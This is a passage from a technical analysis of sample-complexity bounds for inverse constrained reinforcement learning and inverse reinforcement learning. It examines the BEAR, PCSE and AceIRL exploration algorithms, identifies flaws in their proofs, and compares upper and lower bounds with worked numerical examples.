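### Measuring error from the start state

The preprint's second stopping rule adds up the widths along a run from the start and stops when no policy can make the total exceed ε. The preprint presents this rule as sufficient for accuracy at every pair, but the rule gives remote pairs almost no weight. At γ = 0.9 and C = 1, a remote state one step from the start with q = 0.01 adds at most 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09 to the total, even if the learner knows nothing about that state or anything beyond it.

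However, if the goal is only to predict the long-run costs of policies from the start state, the second rule is the right one, and we can justify the order in the theorem. For simplicity, suppose that BEAR plans with the true transition probabilities and updates its widths after every step. Let each episode end with probability 1 − γ after each step, which affects expected totals as discounting does.

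1. As long as BEAR has not stopped, the policy it is about to run collects an expected total width of more than ε. Over K episodes, that is more than Kε.
2. Widths shrink as 1/√N. Up to a logarithmic factor, the first N visits to a pair therefore collect at most σ(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), which is less than 2σ√N.
3. For n steps in all, the sum of these amounts over the pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, so it is at most 2σ√(SA·n).
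4. Episodes last 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so K = (1−γ)n. Then (1−γ)nε is less than 2σ√(SA·n), and solving for n gives n < 4σ²SA/((1−γ)²ε²).

This bound has the same order as the bound for uniform sampling and does not depend on q. The learner may still visit the start state a thousand times for each visit to a remote state, but those extra visits add very little width, and the remote state matters only in proportion to how often an agent can reach it. In a real run, the widths do not always reflect the latest data, and actual visits differ from expected ones. Pseudo-counts account for the difference in visits, and neither problem changes the order as long as the batches of episodes are short.

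The preprint's lemma on advantages contains another mistake that needs repair. It compares errors pair by pair, but the simulation lemma adds them up along the expert's path. BEAR's width for a pair depends only on visits to that pair, while the error in the reward advantage also depends on what happens later. Suppose the learner has tried the shortcut 10,000 times but has been in the halfway state only ten times, and the way on from there is uncertain. The shortcut's width is then small, but the learner knows too little about the detour's value to tell which is better. The mistake is hidden under uniform sampling because all counts are equal, and under BEAR's original stopping rule because every count is large by the end.

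The mistake matters under the second stopping rule, but correcting it adds only a logarithmic factor. A policy that explores until step t and then imitates the expert visits exactly the pairs on which the advantage at step t depends, so the rule also limits the total error along that policy's path. About 1/(1−γ) values of t matter, and σ already includes a factor of that size to account for accumulated errors.

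### Exploration when the reward is unknown

BEAR adapts an earlier algorithm for learning rewards. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, David Lindner, Andreas Krause and Giorgia Ramponi introduce AceIRL, which they describe as the first method for active IRL with sample bounds and no generative model. Its basic version, AceIRL Greedy, also uses widths as rewards. For tasks of H steps, it calculates the largest total width E that any policy can collect after taking a in s at step h:

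E_h(s,a) = min( (H−h)R, width_h(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a)·max over a′ of E_{h+1}(s′,a′) )

The formula uses the estimated probabilities P̂, so the learner can evaluate it, unlike the corresponding quantity in BEAR. AceIRL Greedy stops when four times the largest E at the start state is at most ε. Its bound is Õ(H⁵R²SA/ε²), the same as for uniform sampling with a generative model, so having to reach states from the start state adds no factor of H. One of the five factors of H arises because the reward may differ from step to step, and the paper notes that this factor disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the step.

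AceIRL measures error only from the start state, by comparing how well two policies perform under a true feasible reward. One policy is optimal for that reward, and the other is optimal for an estimated reward in the estimated environment. This avoids the problem of remote states, but the criterion is too easy to satisfy, because each reward in one set (true feasible or estimated) has to match only one reward in the other. Every estimated reward matches the zero reward, which is feasible and makes all policies equally good. In the other direction, a learner that knows a deterministic expert's policy can choose the estimated reward that is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The optimal policy for that reward is the expert's own, which is optimal under every feasible reward, so this one estimated reward matches all of them. The criterion therefore holds with ε = 0 and no transition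 samples.

AceIRL's stopping rule limits the total width under every policy, which is more than this criterion requires. But the proof that the widths are valid has a flaw that hides a factor of S. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to the sum, over all next states, of the absolute error in each state's probability times that state's value. The inequality bounds only the error in an average, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely next states and 100 observations, the average was typically off by at most about 0.05, but the absolute errors add up to about 0.73.

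*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) gives AceIRL's bound with an extra factor of S, as H⁴S²A/ε² plus a smaller term. If this bound counts episodes and the AceIRL paper's bound counts steps, the powers of H agree and the only real difference is the factor of S.

The same paper has an exploration method that avoids convenient pairings of rewards. The method learns a reward mapping, which describes each reward by its value and advantage functions, as Lazzati and colleagues explain. It therefore compares true and estimated rewards that have the same value and advantage functions, and measures the error between them under all policies.

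The method collects data through reward-free exploration, in which an agent explores before it knows the reward. It first finds a policy that visits every part of the environment often enough, relative to how often any other policy could visit it. The sample bound for a fixed dataset contains a coefficient for how poorly the data covers the relevant pairs. Here, the number of actions A replaces that coefficient.

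Finding this policy requires a preparatory phase of order √(H⁹S⁷A⁷K) episodes, where K is the number of episodes in the main phase. The preparatory phase is negligible only when K is extremely large. With H = 10 and the grid's 196 state-action pairs, it is shorter than the main phase only if K exceeds about 10²⁵. The theorem therefore assumes that ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻²³ on this grid, so the result that travel adds little is shown only for very high accuracy.

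Reward-free exploration also has a lower bound, which Metelli and colleagues quote as

Ω( H²SA·(H·ln(1/δ) + S) / ε² )

The error here is the learned policy's loss in performance under whatever reward the agent receives after exploring. When S is large, the bound grows as S² because the data must be good enough for every possible reward. The extra factor of S comes from this requirement, which a learner with a generative model can also face, and not from having to reach other states from the start state. This extra factor doesn't carry over to hard constraints.

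Experiments with AceIRL show what travel can cost in practice. Lindner and co-authors counted the samples each method needed to find a policy whose loss was below 40% of the worst possible loss, averaged over 50 runs:

| Environment | Generative model, uniform | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
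| Random MDPs | 22 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

Having to travel to states adds almost no samples in the random environments and the gridworld. In Four Paths, where the agent must walk down long chains of states, AceIRL Greedy needs about 13 times as many samples as uniform sampling and does worse than random exploration. These figures are for batches of 50 episodes in the first two environments. With batches of 200, AceIRL Greedy needs 52,000 samples in Four Paths because it keeps returning to a place that was uncertain when the batch began. Full AceIRL chooses its policy by predicting how much each one would reduce the widths during the batch, and it needs only 16,160 samples. BEAR also fixes its policy for a whole batch, so it should have the same weakness as AceIRL Greedy.

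### How much travel is proved to add

For a guarantee at every pair, the price depends on how reachable the pairs are. Let q(s,a) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches a pair in one episode. A learner that already knew the best route to each pair could collect its N samples one pair at a time, in an average of

Σ N/q(s,a) episodes

where the sum runs over all pairs. It could do better by using the samples it collects along the way, but if no episode visits the hardest pair more than once, it can never need fewer than N divided by the smallest q(s,a). On the grid, suppose the best policies reach one state with probability 0.01 and all the others with probability 0.5. The total is then 192 × 2N + 4 × 100N = 784N episodes, and the four actions in the remote state account for more than half of them. For a hard constraint with g = 0.1, the sharper count of 2.8 billion samples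 with a generative model would become about 11 billion episodes, not including those needed to discover the routes.

If the learner can plan its exploration accurately, having to travel to the states it samples increases the number of samples needed for a guarantee about long-run costs from the start state by only constant and logarithmic factors. Nobody has proved how many samples that planning takes in ICRL. The reward-mapping result suggests that these samples become negligible as ε approaches zero, but it doesn't show this at practical accuracies.

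## Restricting exploration to policies that could be optimal

BEAR explores wherever its confidence widths are large, even in states that no optimal policy would visit. Suppose the agent in the running example could also walk from s₀ into a hall of 100 empty rooms, with four actions in each. The known reward function is zero in these rooms, and even rough estimates of the dynamics show that walking through them only delays reaching the goal. BEAR would still take nearly all its samples from the hall's 400 state-action pairs.

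The accuracy criterion concerns only policies that are optimal in the true or the estimated problem. Yue and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, Policy-Constrained Strategic Exploration (PCSE). Like BEAR, it searches for the policy that collects the largest total width, but only among policies that could still be optimal.

How many samples this saves depends on where runs start. If errors count only from the actual start state, the learner can ignore the hall. PCSE's formula instead uses the worst possible start distribution, which may place starts inside the hall, so the learner still has to sample the best way out of every room.

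### A cost filter and a reward filter

Let ε_k be the largest total width that any remaining policy can collect after round k. If the widths are valid, the long-run cost of a remaining policy is off by at most ε_k. A policy stays in the running if it passes two filters:

- Cost filter: its estimated long-run cost is at most 4ε_k + b above the lowest that any policy can achieve.
- Reward filter: its estimated long-run reward is at most m_k below that of π̂*, the best policy within the budget in the estimated problem.

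The margin m_k depends on how wrong the estimates are:

m_k = γR/(1−γ)² · ( 2‖P − P̂‖ + ‖π* − π̂*‖ )

Here π* is the best policy within the budget in the true problem. The double bars denote the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities for any state-action pair, or in the action probabilities for any state.

The cost filter tightens as ε_k falls. Let γ = 0.9 and C = 1 in the running example, with a hard constraint and an estimated cost of 1 on the shortcut. PCSE starts with ε₀ = 2.5, so the permitted excess is 10, which is the largest possible long-run cost, and every policy passes. At ε_k = 0.25, the agent may still take the shortcut every time. At 0.1, it may take the shortcut in at most 40% of runs, and at 0.01 in at most 4%. The agent therefore breaks the constraint less often as it learns, which BEAR does not ensure. However, the filter uses a single estimated cost,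 and the estimated set usually contains many. If the learner had picked a cost of 0.001 for the shortcut, the filter would have had no effect until ε_k fell below 0.00025.

The reward filter takes much longer to have any effect. An error of 0.01 in p changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, which makes m_k at least 3.6 when R = 1, although no policy in the example is worth more than 1. The filter does not remove even the policy of waiting forever until the error in p is below 0.0025. By Hoeffding's inequality, ensuring this with 95% confidence takes about 295,000 tries of the shortcut.

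The policy term in m_k is worse, because if π* and π̂* are deterministic and differ in a single state, this term alone is 180, while two policies can differ in value by at most 10. The filter therefore removes nothing until the learner has found π* in every state. A learner that knows the expert's policy can avoid this by comparing rewards with the expert's instead of with those of π̂*. The policy term then disappears because the expert's policy is optimal by assumption.

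### Whether optimal policies always pass

Filtering is safe only if it never removes an optimal policy. For the cost filter, Yue and colleagues prove this by induction, and a slightly shorter version of their argument has three steps:

1. Every policy passes at the start, because the permitted excess is as large as any long-run cost.
2. Suppose that an optimal policy has passed so far. Its true cost is at most b, so its estimated cost is at most b + ε_k. No estimated cost is below zero, so the policy is within b + ε_k of the minimum and passes again.
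3. Suppose that some other policy fails in round k. Later estimates can change its long-run cost by at most 2ε_k, and that of the cheapest policy by as much. Its excess therefore stays above b, which puts it over budget under every later estimate, and it can never become optimal.

The last step explains the 4 in 4ε_k. (The preprint's proof allows an excess of 4ε_k + 2b, but its main text has 4ε_k + b, which is enough for this version.)

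For soft constraints, the second step can fail because the filter compares costs from every possible start state, whereas the budget limits only the average over the actual start distribution. Let b = 1 and γ = 0.9. In 90% of runs, the agent starts where it can incur no cost. In the other 10%, it starts in a state where it can either collect a reward at a cost of 1 on every step or do nothing. The expert always collects. This costs 10 from that state and 1 on average, which is exactly the budget, so the expert is optimal. But its excess from that state is 10, so it fails the filter once ε_k is below 2.25, even if every estimate is perfect. Comparing costs only from the actual start distribution removes the problem. The problem doesn't arise with hard constraints, because the expert's cost is then zero from every state.

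The preprint's reward filter has the wrong sign. It requires a policy to earn at least m_k more than π̂*, which excludes π̂* whenever m_k is positive. The accompanying lemma concludes that π* passes the filter, but it shows only the converse of what is needed, that every policy that passes earns at least as much as π* in the true environment. With −m_k in place of +m_k, π* does pass, because moving from the true to the estimated environment changes the values of π* and π̂* by at most half the transition term each, and the policy term covers any difference between their true values.

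The preprint's sign has a rationale. Policies that earn more than the expert are the ones that reveal constraints, and with −m_k the learner can still explore them if they pass the cost filter.

### Pricing cost and reward during exploration

To find the most informative policy that passes both filters, Yue and colleagues describe each policy by its occupancy measure ρ(s,a), the share of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair. At γ = 0.9, the first step of a run accounts for 10% of this time and the second for 9%. Total width, cost and reward are all weighted sums of ρ, so the search becomes a linear programme that maximises total width subject to one limit on cost and one on reward.

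The Lagrangian replaces the two limits with prices λ₁ and λ₂. For given prices, the agent solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each pair pays

width(s,a) − λ₁·ĉ(s,a) + λ₂·r(s,a)

When both Lagrange multipliers are zero, this is BEAR's problem. The algorithm alternates between small gradient steps that improve ρ and steps that adjust the multipliers. A multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the corresponding limit and falls, but not below zero, while the policy is within it. The step sizes for the multipliers shrink more slowly than those for ρ, so the multipliers adapt faster. The final exploration policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s,a′).

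The linear programme in the preprint contains only the two limits, but it also needs equations that tie the time spent in each state to the probability of getting there. Without them, the solution could put all its weight on a very uncertain state that the agent cannot reach.

Yue and colleagues guarantee only asymptotic convergence, and they assume Slater's condition, which here means that some policy strictly satisfies both limits. With the corrected sign, π̂* is such a policy as long as m_k and ε_k are positive. With the preprint's sign, there may be no policy that satisfies both limits at all.

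### How the filter enters the bound

If PCSE stops in round K, the theorem bounds the number of samples by the smaller of two terms:

n = Õ( min{ σ̌²SA / ((1−γ)²ε_K²), σ²(6ε_{K−1} + b)²SA / (A_min²ε_K²) } )

The left-hand term is the BEAR bound. In the other term, A_min is the smallest cost advantage relative to the lowest-cost policy instead of the expert's. It is defined for the cost function in the true feasible set that is closest to the final estimated cost.

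Apart from the difference between σ and σ̌, the terms differ only in that (6ε_{K−1} + b)/A_min replaces the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). A policy that passes the cost filter has a cost at most 6ε_{K−1} + b above the minimum, because the filter allows 4ε_{K−1} + b and switching between estimated and true costs adds ε_{K−1} twice. Each step with a cost advantage of at least A_min adds at least A_min to this excess. An agent can therefore take at most (6ε_{K−1} + b)/A_min such steps, in expected discounted terms, so the widths at those steps add up over fewer steps than the effective horizon.

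The new term is smaller when A_min exceeds (1−γ)(6ε_{K−1} + b). The table compares the two for γ = 0.9 and ε_K = 0.1.

| Budget b | Previous accuracy ε_{K−1} | A_min | Steps allowed (BEAR: 10) | New term relative to BEAR's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.66 | 230 times smaller |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.66 | 36 times smaller |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 16.6 | 2.8 times larger |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 1.4 times larger |

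In the last row, the learner collected so much data in its final round that the accuracy improved from 2 to 0.1. The filter was still loose when the learner chose its last policy, so the learner gained nothing from filtering, a problem that short rounds avoid.

The preprint takes the minimum in A_min over all state-action pairs. But in every state the lowest-cost action has a cost advantage of zero, so the minimum is zero, the new term is infinite and the theorem reduces to the BEAR bound. The theorem can improve on that bound only if the minimum is restricted to pairs with a positive cost advantage.

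Even then the proof doesn't go through as it stands, because the cost filter puts no limit on how often an agent takes actions with zero cost advantage. These still need as many samples as under BEAR. If there are Z of them, a corrected bound has the order

(σ̌²/ε_K²) · [ Z/(1−γ)² + (SA − Z)(6ε_{K−1} + b)²/A_min² ]

Under a hard constraint, this leaves very little of the saving. The minimum-cost policy has zero cost from every state, so an action's cost advantage equals its cost, which is nonzero only for tempting actions. On a grid with 196 pairs, 10 of them tempting, the filter could save at most about 5% of the samples. It doesn't help with the hall of empty rooms either, since entering a room has zero cost. Only the reward filter rules out entering the rooms, and the proof of the new term doesn't use that filter.

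Like the BEAR bound, the new term also leaves out the cost of reaching remote states.

### Quantities the learner doesn't have

PCSE as written needs several numbers that depend on the true environment.

| Unknown quantity | Where PCSE uses it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Transition error ‖P − P̂‖ | Reward filter | An upper confidence bound |
| Distance between π* and π̂* | Reward filter | None needed if the expert's policy is the reference |
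| True transition probabilities P | Predicting which pairs a policy will visit | The estimates P̂ |
| Advantage gap g | All widths, and so ε_k and the cost filter | A smallest gap worth detecting |

The substitute for the transition error requires many samples because it sums the absolute errors over all possible next states. At γ = 0.9, the reward filter can't remove any policy until this sum is below about 0.056. For a state-action pair that leads to 100 states with equal probability, that typically takes about 20,000 visits. These substitutes make it possible to run PCSE, but the theorem is about the version that uses the true quantities.

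### Four gridworlds and a maze

Yue and colleagues compare PCSE with BEAR and four standard strategies: random exploration, ε-greedy exploration (mostly the action that currently looks best, sometimes a random one), maximum-entropy exploration and upper-confidence-bound exploration. This list and the details below come from the 2024 preprint. On their poster for the published version, they count six competitors rather than five.

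The main tests use four 7-by-7 gridworlds with different forbidden cells. The agent starts in a corner, can move in eight directions and has at most 50 steps. It gets a reward of 1 at the goal, in another corner, and a cost of 1 on a forbidden cell. Each move has a 5% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. An agent next to a forbidden cell therefore has about a 0.6% chance of slipping onto it at each step, so it would have to keep further away to meet a cost budget of exactly zero.

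The discounted reward measures how well the learned policy performs, and the discounted cost measures how safe it is. A third measure, weighted generalized intersection over union (WGIoU), compares the inferred constraint with the true one. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 if the two cover exactly the same cells, regardless of the sizes of the costs. If four cells are forbidden and the learner finds two of them and no other cells, the score is 0.5.

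In all four gridworlds, all six strategies end up at a similar level, close to the expert's, but PCSE reaches it with the fewest samples. The curves are averages over five runs with 68% intervals. The more usual 95% intervals would be more than twice as wide, so small differences between the curves are weak evidence that one strategy is better than another.

In the second and fourth gridworlds, the WGIoU levels off below 1 because the minimal cost set leaves out some of the forbidden cells. The agent would gain nothing by going to these cells, as with the ford in the river example. Even a learner that recovered the minimal cost set perfectly would score below 1, so the shortfall isn't a failure of exploration.

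The Point Maze tests PCSE with continuous states. The agent moves a ball through a 5-by-5-metre maze with one forbidden cell, pushing it in one of eight directions at each step, for at most 500 steps. The state consists of the ball's position, with random noise, and its velocity. Since exact states never repeat, PCSE can't count visits to each one. It instead fits a density model and multiplies the probability of a state by the number of observations, so a state with a probability of 2% after 1,000 observations counts as visited 20 times. Yue and colleagues plot the constraint that PCSE infers, along with reward and cost during training. The sample bounds don't apply to this experiment, because they assume finitely many states.

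These experiments suggest that narrowing the search saves samples, but they hardly test the bounds. Yue and colleagues compare strategies on fixed tasks and do not vary γ, g or ε to see whether the number of samples grows as predicted. They presumably also used much smaller widths than the theory prescribes. Even for γ = 0.7 and g = 0.1, the theoretical widths stay at their cap until a pair has been visited about 1.7 million times, which takes at least 35,000 full episodes.

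A direct test would be feasible on these grids because the experimenter knows the true dynamics and can calculate the true feasible cost set. The test would record how many samples each strategy needs to come within ε of that set. For soft constraints, halving ε should require about four times as many samples if the bound scales correctly with ε. For hard constraints without ties, the number of samples should stop growing once ε is small enough that every sign has to be right.

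## Comparing the bounds with those for learning rewards

Another way to judge the ICRL bounds is to compare them with those for IRL, where the theory is older and includes lower bounds. In IRL, the environment and the expert's policy determine a feasible reward set. Metelli and colleagues define it as all rewards between −1 and 1 under which no action has a positive advantage over the expert's. In a discounted problem these rewards have the form

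r = −ζ·𝟙 + (E − γP)V

where 𝟙 is 1 for actions that the expert never takes and 0 for the rest, and ζ is again non-negative. The formula for costs has the reward advantage A_r in place of −𝟙. If the learner knows the expert's policy, its only error is therefore γ(P − P̂)V.

### The bounds side by side

The 2021 paper by Metelli and co-authors, *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave the first of the upper bounds below.

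| Bound | Access | What ε measures | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, upper (2021) | Generative model | Optimal action-values, for a reference reward | γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) |
| Rewards, upper (AceIRL, 2022) | Trajectories | Value lost, for a reference reward | H⁵SA/ε² |
| Rewards, lower and upper (2023) | Generative model | Single rewards, for the whole set | H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² |
| Costs, upper (uniform sampling, 2024) | Generative model | Long-run costs, for the whole set | γ²C²[R(3+γ)/g + 1 − γ]²SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²) |
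| Costs, upper (BEAR, 2024) | Trajectories | Long-run costs, for the whole set | Same as for uniform sampling |

The orders need two adjustments before they can be compared. First, H corresponds to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and H³ falls to H² if the dynamics are the same at every step, as they are in the discounted problems. Second, measuring ε in single rewards or costs instead of long-run ones removes two powers of the effective horizon. The exponent of the horizon is then 2 for rewards and 4 for costs, and the whole-set bound for rewards has an extra factor of S.

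On the 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the 2021 bound for rewards is about 1.6×10⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound for costs is 24 times larger if the advantage gap g is 10, and about 150,000 times larger if g is 0.1. The bounds for rewards contain no such gap. Metelli and colleagues ask what could take its place, since advantages are undefined without a reward. In ICRL the reward is known, so g is well defined, and the bound can differ between easy and hard problems.

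*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives an earlier and much smaller lower bound for IRL, on the order of S log S trajectories. Metelli and colleagues point out that this bound is for picking one reward out of a finite collection, so it contains no ε and doesn't describe how accurately a learner can recover the feasible set.

### Where the extra S comes from in the upper bound

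The 2023 upper bound rests on a simple inequality. Let x be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities of any state-action pair, adding up the absolute errors over all next states. If the learner knows the expert's policy, the true and estimated reward sets are at most

2Hx/(1 + Hx)

apart. With H = 10 and x = 0.01, that is about 0.18. To get within ε, the learner therefore needs x to be about ε/(2H). Estimating a distribution over S states this accurately takes on the order of S/x² samples, or SH²/ε², and there are SA distributions to estimate. If the dynamics change from step to step there are H times as many, which accounts for the third power of H.

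A standard inequality for the total error would give S·log(1/δ) in the bound. Metelli and colleagues use a sharper one that gives S + log(1/δ). With 49 states and δ = 10⁻⁶, this reduces the term from about 677 to about 63.

The upper and lower bounds match in asymptotic order, but their values differ greatly. For the grid, with 49 states, four actions, H = 12, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.03 and dynamics that are the same at every step, the lower bound is about 64,000 samples and the upper bound is about 13 billion. Most of the difference comes from constants, which multiply to 4,096. In practice, learners can need far fewer samples than such upper bounds, as in the experiment with unknown dynamics in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, where "cost" means what the expert minimises, not a constraint.

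### Hidden actions and hidden patterns

Metelli and colleagues prove the lower bound by constructing problems that look nearly identical but have different feasible reward sets. They use two families of problems, one for each term in the bracket.

The dependence on log(1/δ) comes from a family of problems in which one action, unknown to the learner, is slightly better than the expert's. Every other action, including the expert's, leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. Suppose the better action leads to the good state with probability 0.51, and the agent then stays where it lands for ten steps. If the reward is 1 per step in the good state and −1 in the bad one, the better action is worth 0.2 more than the expert's. For the expert to be optimal, the reward for taking the better action must be at least 0.2 lower than the reward for taking the expert's.

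A learner that identifies the wrong action will accept rewards without this penalty. Each such reward differs from every feasible reward by at least about 0.09 in some entry. This figure is below 0.2 because the error can be spread over several entries. Distinguishing a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.51 takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples, and the learner has to test every action. In general, the difference in probability is of order ε/H, so each action requires about H²·log(1/δ)/ε² samples.

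In one example from the family of problems behind S, the expert's action leads to each of 100 states with a probability of 1%. Any other action raises the probability to 1.1% for half of these states and lowers it to 0.9% for the rest, but the learner doesn't know which half is which. For every possible split, some reward function is 1 in the more likely states and −1 in the others. Under that reward, an action with that split has a higher expected reward than the expert's, so it needs a penalty.

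To find out which rewards need a penalty, the learner has to recover most of the pattern, which means telling probabilities of 1.1% from 0.9%. This takes on the order of 0.01/0.001² = 10,000 samples. If only one reward mattered, and it was chosen in advance, the learner would just need to estimate the probability of landing in a state with a reward. That probability is 0.55 if the reward matches the pattern and typically about 0.5 if it doesn't, and telling these apart takes on the order of 100 samples. The first count is larger by a factor of 100, which is the number of next states.

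The formal proof uses Fano's inequality. Identifying one of about 2^S patterns takes an amount of information proportional to S, and a single sample provides very little, so the inequality gives a lower bound on the number of samples. With the theorem's constants, the S term is larger than the log(1/δ) term unless δ is below e^(−0.4S), which is about 3×10⁻⁹ for 49 states. For any ordinary confidence level, the number of samples therefore grows with the square of the number of states.

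### Why hard constraints avoid the extra S

The accuracy criterion for ICRL also covers every feasible cost at once, but the bound has no extra S. In the 2024 preprint, Yue and colleagues derive the bound from six inequalities, each limiting the error in a function's estimated average. Hoeffding's inequality justifies such a limit only if the function doesn't depend on the samples used to estimate its average.

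| What the learner estimates | Function being averaged | Is Hoeffding's inequality enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | Expert's reward value, true environment | Yes |
| Transitions | Expert's reward value, estimated environment | No, but the proof can avoid it |
| Expert's policy | Expert's reward value, true environment | Yes, with the missing immediate reward restored |
| Expert's policy | Expert's reward value, estimated environment | No, but the proof can avoid it |
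| Transitions | Long-run cost V of a true feasible cost | Only for one cost chosen in advance |
| Transitions | Long-run cost V of an estimated cost | No |

The proof doesn't need reward values from the estimated environment because the error |A_r − Â_r| is the same whether one starts from the true set or the estimated one. A single bound on this error therefore covers both halves of the comparison. The bound follows from the simulation lemma with P and P̂ exchanged, together with the expert's true action-values.

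The two inequalities about V matter only for soft constraints, because V is zero under a hard constraint. Under a hard constraint, the learner needs only one number for each action, the average next-state value under the known reward. In the example with 100 next states, it only has to learn whether the action leads to more reward than the expert's action, and doesn't have to recover the pattern. If there are no ties, the sharper sample count for hard constraints is therefore enough to learn the whole set of costs, and for each state-action pair it grows only logarithmically with S.

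Knowing the reward doesn't help in the same way if the learner looks for a correction to the reward instead of a cost. The feasible corrections are the feasible rewards minus the known reward. Subtracting the known reward leaves all distances unchanged, so the hidden patterns still matter. In their ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues nevertheless state a bound on the Hausdorff distance for corrections without the extra S. Their argument supports this bound for a reference correction, but the lower bound for rewards rules it out for the whole set of feasible corrections when S is large.

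### Why soft constraints seem to need it

With a positive budget, V can differ from one feasible cost to another, and the hidden patterns return. Suppose that the budget is 1 and γ = 0.9. The expert takes an action that costs exactly 1 and ends the run. A tempting alternative earns more reward but leads to one of 100 rooms, with equal probability, where the agent has no choices and may incur a cost before the run ends. The expert is optimal if the alternative's total cost exceeds the budget:

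c(alternative) + 0.9 × (average cost of the rooms) > 1

Each room's cost can be anything between 0 and C_max, and the lowest feasible cost for the alternative depends on all of them. Suppose the learner tries the alternative 10,000 times. For a cost function that charges 1 in each of 50 rooms chosen beforehand, the estimated average cost is typically off by about 0.004. The feasible set also contains a cost function that charges 1 in exactly the rooms that came up less often than expected, and for that one the estimate is off by about 0.04. Reducing the error to 0.004 for every cost function at once takes about a million tries, 100 times as many.

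A better estimator can't avoid this. If the alternative favours a hidden half of the rooms, each pattern produces a different feasible cost set, so a learner that recovers the set accurately has also identified the pattern. The argument from Fano's inequality then applies as it does for rewards. But the example depends on the definition of minimality. The published conditions allow costs in rooms that the expert never enters, and a stricter definition that set those costs to zero would rule out the example.

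If the published definition stands, the preprint's bound for soft constraints needs either a stronger inequality or a weaker claim. The stronger inequality, which Metelli and colleagues use for rewards, multiplies the error in predicting long-run costs by about √S. The error in the reward advantage stays the same, because all costs share one reward. Without logarithms, the bracket in the bound becomes

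R(3+γ)/g + (1−γ)√S

On the grid with g = 0.1, this repair raises the bound by about 3%, because the first term is 39 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.7. With g = 10, the bound becomes about five times larger. The repair has little effect for small gaps mainly because the existing bound is already so loose.

The weaker claim would cover only a reference cost fixed in advance. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* suggests an intermediate claim. The paper's error terms contain the logarithm of a covering number, which is the number of representatives needed so that every reward under consideration is close to one of them. This logarithm is zero for a single reward and grows in proportion to S for all possible value functions on S states.

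The same idea works for costs. Suppose an engineer knows that the cost is a weighted sum of five features, such as speed near pedestrians and distance from the kerb, but doesn't know the weights. The expert's long-run cost is the same weighted sum of five long-run totals, one for each feature. These totals don't depend on the samples or the weights, so the learner can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each total and combine the errors. If the weights are bounded, the guarantee holds for every choice of weights, and a number that depends on the five features replaces the factor of S.

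### Whether costs are harder to learn than rewards

In the ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues conclude that ICRL requires 1/(1−γ)² times as many samples as learning a correction to the reward. They get this factor by dividing one upper bound by another, which can't prove that costs are harder to learn. A proof would need a lower bound for costs that exceeds an upper bound for rewards.

No lower bound for ICRL appears to have been published since the preprint listed it as future work. The lower bound for IRL doesn't carry over automatically, because IRL isn't a special case of ICRL. If the known reward is zero everywhere and the constraint is hard, every action has the same value as the expert's and the minimal cost is zero, so there is nothing to learn.

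For hard constraints, though, the hidden-action family gives a simple lower bound. Suppose a good state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, a bad state gives 0, and the agent has no choices in either. In every other state, the expert's action leads to the good or bad state with equal probability. Each alternative action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + x or 1/2 − x, and the learner doesn't know which. The alternative's reward advantage is γx/(1−γ) in the first case, so it needs a cost, and −γx/(1−γ) in the second, so it doesn't. Confusing the two cases causes the largest possible error, C_max.

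For small x, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which Metelli and colleagues also use, implies that telling the two cases apart takes at least ln(1/(4δ))/(8x²) samples. The gap here is g = γx/(1−γ), so in terms of g this is

γ²·ln(1/(4δ)) / (8(1−γ)²g²) samples per alternative.

For a problem the size of the grid, with two of the 49 states used as the good and bad states, the lower bound is about 230,000 samples at g = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The sharper upper bound for hard constraints was 2.8 billion. Two powers of the effective horizon account for a factor of 100 of the difference, and constants and logarithms account for the rest. For a fixed gap, when there are no ties and the learner knows the expert's policy, the correct exponent of the effective horizon is therefore between 2 and 4, so the exponent of 6 in the published bound is too high.

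One can also make the comparison in the other direction. For tasks with H steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and dynamics that are the same at every step, the argument behind the sharper count gives an upper bound of

2H⁴·ln(2SAH/δ)/g² samples per state-action pair

for recovering the whole set of costs under a hard constraint. Let S = 10,000, A = 4, H = 12, δ = 1/32 and g = 1. The upper bound for costs is then about 29 billion samples in total. The lower bound for recovering the whole feasible reward set to within ε = 0.01 is about 225 billion. In this case costs are provably *easier* to learn than rewards, even though the published bounds suggest the opposite.

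The result makes sense because, under a hard constraint, the learner only has to decide whether each action is tempting, while the feasible reward set depends on the full distribution of next states. But the comparison depends on the gap. With g = 0.1, the upper bound for costs rises to about 2.9 trillion, above the lower bound for rewards, so the two bounds no longer show which problem is harder. Nobody has shown either problem to be harder under soft constraints.

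### Large state spaces and imperfect experts

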